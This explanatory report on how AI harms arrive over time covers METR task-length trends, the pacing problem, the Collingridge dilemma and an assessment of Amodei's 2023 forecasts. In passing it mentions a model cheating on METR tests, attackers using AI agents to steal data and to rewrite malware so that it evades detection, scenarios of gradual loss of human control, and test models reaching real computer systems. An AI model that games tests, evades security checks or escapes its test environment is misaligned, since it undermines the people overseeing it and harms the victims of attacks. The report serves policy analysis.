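# Near-term, mid-term and long-term AI harms, and how democratic institutions can keep pace with them

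## AI harms over time and why governments fall behind

An AI harm is damage that an artificial intelligence system causes, or helps to cause, to people, groups or institutions. Present-day examples include scams, blackmail and nonconsensual sexual images. A risk is a possible harm, which people judge by its likelihood and severity. Writers often classify harms as near-term, mid-term or long-term, depending on when they expect them. Governments have to deal with all three at once, using procedures that take years, while the technology changes within months.

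Most current concern is about general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do many kinds of task. Chatbots run on these models, as do agents, which carry out a series of actions on a computer with little supervision. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, so models lose the label quickly. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, groups the risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market. Some of these risks have already caused documented harm, while others remain uncertain but could be severe.

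AI capabilities change fastest, use spreads more slowly and unevenly, and effects on society usually come last. By February 2026, at least 700 million people used a leading AI system every week, according to Bengio and colleagues. The share of people using AI had passed half in some countries but probably remained below a tenth across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Effects on society take longer because employers, schools and criminals first have to find out what AI is useful for, and they cannot tell that from good test scores alone. In March 2026, METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, looked at AI-written code changes that had passed a standard set of automated tests. Project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them, according to METR's *Notes*.

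Harms can also arrive out of order. Mass unemployment would require millions of people to use AI, whereas one attacker with a capable model could break into a hospital's computer systems. A ministry that waits for effects to appear in its statistics will therefore learn of some harms too late, and one that looks only at AI test scores will prepare for changes that employers have not yet made.

### Measuring the speed by task length

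The usual measure of AI capability is task length, which is how long the hardest tasks an AI can complete would take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a METR paper, introduced this measure. The paper's term for it is "time horizon", which is unrelated to the periods over which people expect harms.

METR pays professionals to do a set of software tasks as fast as they can, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts every task six times. To the results METR fits a logistic curve,

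P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β log T)),

where T is the human time and β is negative, because longer tasks are harder. The 50% task length is the point where the curve crosses one half, which is where log T = −α/β. METR also reads the curve at 80%, a stricter standard. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is the page where it posts the current values.

For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, those values are about 17 hours at 50% success and about 3 hours at 80%, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an online reference entry that draws on METR's data file as of October 6, 2026. *METR Benchmarking* also reports METR's latest estimate that task length has doubled about every 129 days among models released since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days.

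Other estimates differ because they cover other years or other work. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives separate rates for different starting years. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, estimates the rate for hacking tasks in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* For ordinary text-based work, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings of AI output from people with experience in the relevant jobs for *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*.

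| Source | Tasks | Period or models | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR, January 2026 | Software, 50% success | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days |
| Metavert, from METR data of October 2026 | Software, 50% success | Models since 2023 | 129 days |
| METR, January 2026 | Software, 50% success | Models since 2024 | 89 days |
| AISI, estimate of February 2026 | Hacking, 80% success | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
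| Mertens and colleagues, July 2026 | Text-based work | Mid-2024 to autumn 2025 | 2.7 months |

The last row reflects how weakly success depends on task length in this data, and does not mean that AI is mastering office work faster than it is mastering software. Over those fifteen months, success on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% to 70%, a gain of 0.44 in log-odds (the logarithm of successes divided by failures). Doubling the length of a task lowers the log-odds by only about 0.08, so the gain is equivalent to a roughly fortyfold increase in task length. That is between five and six doublings, or one every 2.7 months or so.

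How sharply AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer matters more to a government than the doubling time. On METR's software tasks it falls steeply, so AI can quickly go from nearly always failing at tasks of a given length to nearly always succeeding. Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a crashing wave. In most text-based work they found a rising tide, with AI improving gradually on tasks of every length. This gives governments more warning but affects most kinds of work. Mertens and colleagues conclude that governments still have time to build institutions that can respond to job losses. Their projection for 2030, that AI will succeed on 88% to 97% of the tasks at a minimally sufficient standard, assumes that recent progress continues, and they treat it as an upper bound.

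### What task length leaves out

Task length measures how difficult a task is, not how long an AI works on its own, and agents usually finish in a fraction of the human time. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has a clear goal and an automatic check. The human comparison is with a capable newcomer to a project, not with someone who has worked on it for years. An AI with a task length of eight hours therefore cannot necessarily do a full day of a given person's job.

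Thomas Kwa, the original paper's first author, wrote for METR (2026) that many people also overstate how precise the numbers are. They are least precise for the strongest models. METR's January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and it calls any result above 16 hours unreliable. For one model, METR (2026) could give no robust figure because the estimate ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating. The trend is more reliable than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift a model's task length by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

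Test results also depend on how much computing the model is allowed to use. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, testers raised the limit on hacking tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The estimated length of task that the most capable models could complete rose from about 2 hours to about 14, and the upward trend in task length over the past year became about 60% steeper. A test with a low token limit can therefore understate both what a well-funded attacker could do and how quickly that is changing.

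Each doubling of task length is also not an equal step in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found the move from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much easier than the move from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This is a problem for the popular practice of extrapolating capability from task length. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, McGuire uses a four-month doubling time to calculate that models will be "250 times more capable" by the 2028 presidential election. Eight doublings would make task length about 250 times greater, but there is no accepted way to convert that into a multiple of capability.

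The most important gap in models' abilities is probably judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's newest results, which include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review. Models were weaker on tasks where success can't be checked automatically. When asked to design new tests of AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, also found uneven progress. It sped up around the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, but one of Epoch's four measures showed no acceleration. That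 measure allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

### The institutions that have to keep up

Legislatures write binding rules and set the budgets of other public bodies. US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI-related bills in 2025, by McGuire's account, while federal regulation stayed close to zero. Regulators turn a statute's general wording into specific duties, then check compliance and punish violations. They can move faster than a legislature, but only within the powers it has given them. Courts apply existing law to new facts and can order compensation, mostly after someone has suffered a loss and sued.

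Public testing institutes supply knowledge that the other institutions need and mostly cannot produce themselves. When AISI published its first report on AI trends in December 2025, the UK government described the aim as being able "to understand these systems as they evolve, not after the fact". AISI's *Blog* lists tests of new models, a joint assessment with its US counterpart of the Kimi K3 model's cyber capabilities, and voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models. These institutes can issue warnings, but only a body with legal powers can impose a ban or a fine.

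Audit bodies, such as the UK's National Audit Office, check afterwards whether agencies did what the law required and whether the money achieved anything. Elections let voters remove the people in charge and tell their successors what matters, but this feedback is slow. At the current rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would double eleven times during a four-year term. McGuire notes that AI played no part in the 2024 presidential election, though he expects it to be the leading issue in 2028.

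### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Lawyers use the term "pacing problem" for the gap that opens when technology changes faster than the laws and institutions that govern it. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Ali, 2026) traces the idea to a 2011 work by Gary Marchant and co-authors and, before that, to David Collingridge. The gap opens because the text of a law stays the same until it is revised, and the institutions that could revise it are slow to do so.

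If a bill takes two years from first draft to entry into force, the length of tasks AI can complete grows about fiftyfold in that time at METR's current rate, with a confidence interval of 25 to 130 times. At the older rate of one doubling every 196 days, it would have grown about thirteenfold. By the time the law applies, the model its drafters had in mind is long out of date, even if the harms have grown much less than task length.

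Specialists have trouble keeping up as well. In December 2025 the UK government announced that the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. By February AISI's internal estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded that trend. In January 2026 Cotra forecast that the longest task length at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Seven weeks later, after a new model reached about 12 hours, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called the forecasts for software much too conservative.

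A faster legislature would still face the difficulty that Collingridge described in *The social control of technology* (1980). A technology is easy to steer early in its life, when nobody knows its effects. Wikipedia's *Collingridge dilemma* (2016) quotes him as writing, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and by the time the need is apparent, change has become expensive and slow. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, suggests that the effects are unknown early on because a young technology is still changing, and they become visible only once people have built it into products, deployed it widely and come to depend on it.

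Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are a clear case from before AI. Chemists developed them as refrigerants in the late 1920s to replace flammable and poisonous gases, and nobody had a reason to study their effects high in the atmosphere. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. By then the gases were in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans around the world. Governments agreed to restrict them in 1987 under the Montreal Protocol. A ban in 1930 would have cost very little, but there was no evidence of harm to justify it.

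According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, people often cite Collingridge but seldom engage with his work in depth. His remedy deserves as much attention as the dilemma. He argued for decisions that people can easily reverse or correct once they learn more, and did not think better prediction would solve the problem. He used case studies to show how entrenched interests, competition, long lead times and scale make a mature technology hard to change.

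The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma therefore need different solutions. Faster procedures help with the pacing problem, but even a parliament that could pass a law in a week would not know what to write in the first year of a technology. The Collingridge dilemma calls for rules that are easy to change and for earlier knowledge of harm. Until governments have that knowledge, they face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. They may entrench measures that do not work if they regulate early, but the damage may already be done if they wait for conclusive data.

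## Sorting harms by time horizon

A government that cannot wait for conclusive data or regulate everything at once often begins by sorting harms by when it expects them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, presented one such sorting to US senators on 25 July 2023. It is simple enough to use, though Amodei named a harm that did not fit it.

### Amodei's three groups

Amodei's *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) divides AI risks into three groups. "Short-term" risks are already present in AI systems or about to be, such as those involving privacy, copyright, bias, factual accuracy, and the generation of misinformation or propaganda. "Medium-term" risks were those that society would face in two to three years, between mid-2025 and mid-2026. By then, AI might be good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse it for large-scale destruction, above all in biology.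 It might also change the balance of power between nations. "Long-term" risks, which have no date, come from systems that act in the world with growing autonomy, and they range from catastrophic mistakes to a threat to humanity as a whole.

Amodei dated the middle group by extrapolation. He roughly measured an AI system's power by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed and the efficiency of the algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips was growing two to five times a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling about every year. Together, these rates would multiply a system's power by 6 to 20 times a year, or by 32 to 8,000 times over two to three years.

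It is hard to infer much about any particular skill from such a wide range, but Anthropic had also tested one directly. It spent six months working with biosecurity experts to learn whether AI models could supply the difficult steps in a biological attack that can't be found on Google or in textbooks. The models of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw a substantial risk that models two to three years later would fill in all of them unless developers added safeguards. That period has now ended, so the forecast can be checked.

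Amodei urged the senators to concentrate on the middle group and to write policy for the technology of two to three years ahead. He said that this period posed the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023). The three groups, however, do not separate imminence from severity. The near-term group depends on what already exists, the middle one on the date, and the long-term one on how capable the AI is, so some harms belong in more than one group. Amodei gave the example of employment, which he expected AI to affect differently in each period.

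### Four meanings of "near-term" and "long-term"

Other writers had been mixing the same things for years. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, looked at how researchers in AI ethics used the two terms and found four separate dimensions in them:

- **Capabilities:** whether a problem comes from current AI or from much more advanced AI.
- **Impacts:** whether society feels the effects now or far in the future.
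- **Certainty:** whether people understand the problem well or can only speculate about it.
- **Extremity:** whether the effects could be especially large.

Some authors have defined near-term issues by one measure and long-term issues by another. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, defined near-term issues by their impacts, as those that society is "grappling with today". He defined long-term issues by AI's capabilities, as those that arise only, or much more, when AI is far more advanced. An effect of today's AI that appears in twenty years does not clearly fit either definition.

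The confusion has also led people to argue past each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by pointing to a survey in which few experts expected it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the real disagreement was over how important and how feasible it was to work on the problem now.

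All four dimensions are matters of degree, and they are often correlated, since the largest possible harms tend to be the most speculative. A government still has reason to record them separately because they affect different decisions. The capability date determines when a testing institute needs its tests ready, while the impact date determines when hospitals or job centres need money. Certainty affects how costly a measure the government can justify, and extremity affects how much it could lose by waiting.

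### The middle period

Even authors who use dates draw the lines in different places. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda for AI forecasters, draws them at two and five years. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, which draws on a survey, looks at three specific years. Baum's *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020) defines the periods by the technology instead of by dates.

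| Source | Near | Middle | Far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei | Present or imminent | Two to three years away | No date |
| *Forecasting AI Progress* | Under two years | Two to five years | Over five years |
| World Economic Forum | 2026 | 2028 | 2036 |
| Prunkl and Whittlestone | Immediate | Five to ten years, as an example | Very far in the future |
| Baum | AI that exists or has a clear path to deployment | Everything in between | AI with at least human-level general intelligence |

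*Forecasting AI Progress* would thus classify a harm seven years away as long-term, while Prunkl and Whittlestone would classify it as mid-term. Two ministries using these different definitions could agree completely about the harm and still put it in different categories.

Baum wrote about the mid-term because researchers had neglected it. Legal scholars had already made this complaint in Harvard Law School's *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context*, which describes a period when AI could transform societies while remaining mostly under human control. Baum suggested that the period might interest both "presentists", who want to work on existing AI, and "futurists", who worry about radically more capable AI. He also said it might interest neither group and be a "dead zone", too far off for presentists and too insignificant for futurists.

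Baum's evidence was mixed. It was unclear whether AI developers would cooperate in the middle period, or whether research towards human-level AI would be profitable early on. His best case concerned public institutions, because they last. The UN Security Council still has the five permanent members it had in 1945, despite many calls for reform. Similarly, a body that a government sets up to deal with today's chatbots may later have to deal with much more capable systems. The middle period is therefore useful to governments mainly for planning, because they still have time to build an institution for it and can already form some idea of what that institution will need to do.

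Baum warned that his definitions described the world in 2019 and 2020, and that a technology can move from one group to another over time. AI that is "long-term" by his definition might also arrive soon. In the surveys he compared, AI researchers gave dates for human-level AI that were spread over many decades, some of them soon.

### A procedure in five steps

None of these authors set out a procedure for officials, but their distinctions suggest one. For each harm, an official can do five things:

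1. **Date the capability.** Estimate when an AI system could do what the harm requires, as a range of years, and name a test that would show it.
2. **Date the impact.** Estimate when people would start to suffer damage and how long it would last.
3. **State the certainty.** Say whether the evidence consists of documented cases, test results, extrapolation or argument alone.
4. **State the extremity.** Say how many people the harm could reach, how badly, and whether anyone could undo it.
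5. **Set a date for review.** Choose a day on which someone has to look at the first four entries again.

The review has to come early enough to leave time for a response. If a law takes two years and the capability could arrive in July 2025, work on the law has to start by July 2023, the month Amodei testified. Even with his later date of July 2026, work has to start by July 2024. Reviews also have to be frequent enough to keep up with the technology. At METR's latest rate, task length grows about 2.7-fold in six months and sevenfold in a year.

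Officials also need a list of harms. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is probably the fullest, with 1,725 risks collected from 74 existing frameworks. Its "timing" category records whether a risk occurs before or after developers deploy the AI, not how many years away it is. About 13% of the risks fall before deployment and 62% after it, while the remaining 25% span both phases or have no stated timing. A scam this afternoon and a loss of control in 2045 would both count as "post-deployment", so the 62% is not the share of harms still to come.

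Slattery and colleagues also did not record how likely or severe each risk is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) fills part of this gap with a Delphi study, in which experts give ratings over several rounds. The 272 participants assessed the repository's 24 types of risk for the period 2025 to 2030. Their ratings can help judge how certain and how extreme a harm is, but a single window cannot separate a harm due in 2026 from one due in 2030, and it leaves out anything later.

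### Four harms, as of July 2023

An official who followed the five steps in July 2023, with Amodei's testimony available, could have started with biased hiring software. The capability and the harm both already existed, so both dates were "now". The official could be fairly certain that some systems discriminated, but less certain how many applicants those systems had turned away. Each rejection does limited damage, but a single product can repeat the same mistake for every employer that uses it.

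The testimony gives a date range for when AI might be able to assist a biological attack, mid-2025 to mid-2026, but no date for an attack itself. An attack also requires a person who wants to carry one out and can obtain the materials, so it might come years after the capability or never. "Medium-term" therefore described what AI might be able to do, but readers could easily mistake it for a forecast of an attack. The evidence was a partial test result plus an extrapolation, but the possible damage was enormous.

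Job loss needs more than one entry. Baum notes that some authors class "wide-scale loss of jobs" as a long-term issue, and that the most widespread losses may require AI that can match human thinking in general. Copywriters or translators can lose work long before that. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* makes a similar division, with one category for inequality and worse jobs and another for AI that destabilises economic systems that rely on human effort. A practical rule is to split a harm whenever its versions depend on different capabilities. The versions also call for different policies, since retraining might help a translator but would do little good if AI could do nearly every job.

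There was no estimated date for when AI systems would be capable enough to cause a loss of human control. Amodei linked this risk to autonomy, and noted that most AI systems in 2023 were passive and only talked to users. Officials could therefore watch for systems that carried out long tasks on their own. The case for the risk rested mainly on argument, and the worst outcome was human extinction.

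| Harm | Capability | Impact | Certainty | Extremity | Review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biased hiring software | Exists | Now | High that it happens, low on its scale | Moderate for each person, many people | July 2024 |
| AI-assisted biological attack | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | After the capability, or never | Low: partial tests and extrapolation | Mass death | January 2024 |
| Job loss in some occupations | Exists for some tasks | Now and over the next few years | Moderate | Serious for the workers, mostly recoverable | July 2024 |
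| Job loss across most work | No agreed date | Probably years after the capability | Low: mainly argument | Very high, hard to reverse | January 2024 |
| Loss of human control | No agreed date | Unknown | Low: mainly argument | Up to human extinction | January 2024 |

The entries are judgments, and another official might change several of them. Review is due every six months for any harm that is extreme or has no capability date, and every year for the rest. Undated harms are the most speculative, but they need frequent review because officials have no approaching date to prompt them to look again, and the harms could otherwise stay in the "long-term" column indefinitely.

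### Present systems with lasting effects

Current AI can also do damage far into the future. Baum gives the example of the B-52H, an American bomber from the 1960s that the air force plans to keep flying through the 2050s. AI software installed in it today could stay there for decades. Military computer systems have lasted that long before. A 2016 report found that some US nuclear weapon systems still used 8-inch floppy disks from the 1970s. The bomber's software would be near-term AI by Baum's definition, but it could have effects in what most people would call the long term.

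Social effects can also last. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from current algorithms could make inequality permanently worse, and whether applications that rely on large amounts of data are already changing what people regard as private. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) identifies five areas where AI could cause lasting change: science, cooperation, power, values, and epistemics (how people come to know and believe things).

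The impact entry for such harms needs an end date as well as a start date. Harm from hiring software starts with the first unfair rejection, but it may continue for as long as the rejected applicants earn less than they otherwise would have. It also lasts at least as long as employers keep the software. A public employer that signs a ten-year contract for an untested system turns a near-term harm into a long-term one.

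When a harm ends can affect how it compares with others. Baum points out that later AI will probably have larger effects on the society of its own time, but that near-term AI's effects look larger when those on later periods are counted too. An official who records only when harms start will underestimate the effects of near-term AI.

### Small harms that add up

The hardest cases for the procedure are catastrophes that no single entry would reveal. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence without a sudden jump in AI capability or any AI system plotting to seize power.

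Their argument is that economies and governments serve people reasonably well today partly because they depend on people's work, as well as on their votes and purchases. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of US GDP for more than a century. If AI replaces much of that labour, households will have less to spend, and companies will have less reason to produce what households want. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits will have less need to keep its citizens content. The companies that gain can use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which brings them further gains. Competition makes it hard for any one firm to hold back, because rivals that hand more decisions to AI will be faster and cheaper.

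Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people stay rich but have a shrinking say in what the economy does. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines any such outcome as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of ever regaining it, so dependence on AI alone is not enough.

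Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a more violent route. She contrasts "decisive" risk, in which one extremely capable AI causes a sudden catastrophe, with "accumulative" risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. In her scenario, set in 2040, fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people no longer trust the information they receive, and governments are too busy with crises at home to respond together.

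Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that existing kinds of AI could make catastrophes with other causes more likely, for example by worsening a rivalry between major powers that ends in war.

These arguments work much better as warnings about what a list of separate harms leaves out than as forecasts. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites the COVID-19 pandemic. The pandemic shows how quickly a shock can spread, but it is poor evidence that societies cannot recover from one.

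Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues both include only the feedback that makes things worse. People who lose jobs or influence may organise and resist, which could slow or reverse the process. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop it. Their answer, that economic power would bring political and cultural power, explains how resistance could fail but doesn't establish that it would fail everywhere.

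*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about the small harms themselves. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgments or take over personal decisions. The most common severe form, a serious potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers do not know why. Users also rated these conversations better than average, so complaints would be an unreliable way to find them. The study concerns individuals, and Sharma and colleagues describe the loss of influence over whole institutions as a more permanent and pervasive problem. The study therefore supports an entry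 for a small present harm, but provides little evidence about whether such harms will add up to a catastrophe.

Harms can make one another worse, and adding up the separate entries would miss that danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five social systems each have a 10% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is 1 in 100,000. If instead the systems form a chain in which each failure has a 50% chance of causing the next, the chance is 0.1 × 0.5⁴, or 1 in 160. The difference comes entirely from the links between the systems, which the five steps do not record.

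Officials can deal with this by noting which other harms each harm would worsen and giving each combination its own entry. Someone also has to be responsible for that entry. Kasirzadeh proposes central control of advanced AI development for decisive risks and, for accumulative ones, a network of sectoral bodies that share data. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise concludes that much of the work to address gradual loss of control would have to happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and whether people's basic needs are met.

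The combined entry can also have measurable signs. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, labour's share of national income should fall well below 60%, and governments should come to rely less on taxes from people's work. Economic growth would be a poor guide, because the economy could appear to thrive during relative disempowerment.

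## How a 2023 sorting had held up by late 2026

Amodei's middle period ran from July 2025 to July 2026, so his forecasts can now be compared with events. He was broadly right about hacking and partly right about biology. His sorting was least helpful on autonomy, where a mild form of a harm he had classed as long-term appeared during the middle period.

### How to grade a forecast

To grade a forecast, an official needs the claim, its deadline, a test of whether it came true, and the outcome. It is best to write the test before looking at the outcome, because hindsight makes vague claims look accurate. Amodei set no tests, so anyone grading his testimony has to infer them from his wording.

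If the forecaster gave a probability, the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Amodei spoke only of a "substantial risk", which could mean 70% or 20%. If the event happened, a 70% forecast would score (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and a 20% forecast would score 0.64.

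A sorting can also be wrong about when a harm will arrive, how much damage it will do, or which group it belongs in. The group is wrong if officials place the harm with others that need different treatment, for example by leaving a present problem among the distant ones. An error of a few months in the date is usually harmless unless it also puts the harm in the wrong group.

### Biological weapons

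Amodei forecast that AI could fill in the missing steps of a biological attack, which he thought could greatly widen the range of people able to carry one out. The forecast applied only if developers added no safeguards, so a fair test is whether, by July 2026, a model without safeguards could guide people with little training through those steps.

In 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4, which it called a precaution prompted by the model's improving test results. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies took similar steps that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. That is a weaker finding than evidence that the models did help.

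The best direct evidence comes from a randomised trial that ran from late June to late August 2025, just as Amodei's period was beginning. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks, without teaching them how. Together the tasks modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without safety filters.

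Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). But about 69% of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, though this difference could have been due to chance. The people with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

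So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to succeed, so they overestimated both how well the novices would do and how much AI would help them. The trial was also easier than a real attack, since participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

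Novices did much better when the work stayed on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that access to AI made their answers 4.16 times as accurate. On three of the four sets of problems with expert results for comparison, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The two studies used models of about the same age, so the difference in results probably has more to do with laboratory work itself than with the models. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

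*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two earlier, smaller human studies, a 2024 exercise with 15 teams and a trial with 30 experts using Claude 3. Neither found a significant benefit. In a later controlled trial, Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' performance by about 2.5. Help from AI seems to have grown, but the studies measured different things, so their results do not form a single trend.

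Trials of mid-2025 models can't show what the models of mid-2026 could do, so the main evidence on the later models is Anthropic's own judgments. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could help people make known chemical or biological weapons, and the higher threshold, CB-2, if it could help them make novel ones. In June 2026, a month before Amodei's period ended, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

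Anthropic came to the same conclusion about two later models. In September it decided that Claude Opus 5.5's weaknesses limited its ability to replace scarce human experts (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). In November it decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of one exercise. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, agreed with the decision but was not convinced that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

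The higher threshold had changed by then. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that CB-2 used to describe a model that could assist "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the new wording, the model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers seems closer to the old threshold than the new one. "Not CB-2" is therefore less reassuring than it would have been a year earlier.

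Anthropic has also become less sure that its models can't help trained users do dangerous research. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company considered its 2025 models well below the level at which they could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user with such research, but said of current models, "we cannot make that same assurance". The attempts it blocked came from scientists, one of whom wanted help with a grant application for work on a mosquito-borne virus. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company was uncertain what the scientists intended, and that such research can also lead to vaccines.

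Amodei was therefore right that the danger would grow quickly, and roughly right about when. The evidence does not establish that AI could fill in all the missing pieces by July 2026, or that it greatly widened the range of possible attackers. The strongest signs that AI helps concern people who already have training and resources. Only another trial, with current models, could show whether newer models help novices in the laboratory. If they do, his date was slightly early, and if they don't, he overestimated the severity.

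### Hacking

Amodei also warned that within two to three years people could misuse AI "on a grand scale" for cyberattacks. A reasonable test is whether, by July 2026, attackers were using AI to run large operations they could not have managed without it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state espionage operator each attacked many victims in campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. One criminal used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software provider and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A group that Anthropic associates with Russian espionage used agents to rewrite its malware whenever security products detected it. People still chose the targets and reviewed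 what the agents had stolen.

The attackers did this without the most capable models. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. The cases are the most notable Anthropic found, and it does not present them as typical. They show that such attacks are possible, but not how common they are or how much AI has added to cybercrime overall.

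This was Amodei's most accurate forecast, at least on timing. The severity is harder to judge because he applied the phrase "large-scale destruction" to the middle group as a whole. The documented damage was mainly theft, spying and extortion, which were serious for the victims but fell well short of that.

Some of his other claims about the middle period are too vague to grade. For example, he said AI could change the balance of power between nations, but he didn't say how to measure the change.

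### Autonomy

Amodei placed loss of control in his long-term group of harms, which had no date and ranged up to a threat to humanity. In July 2026, two companies disclosed that models being tested had got into real computer systems.

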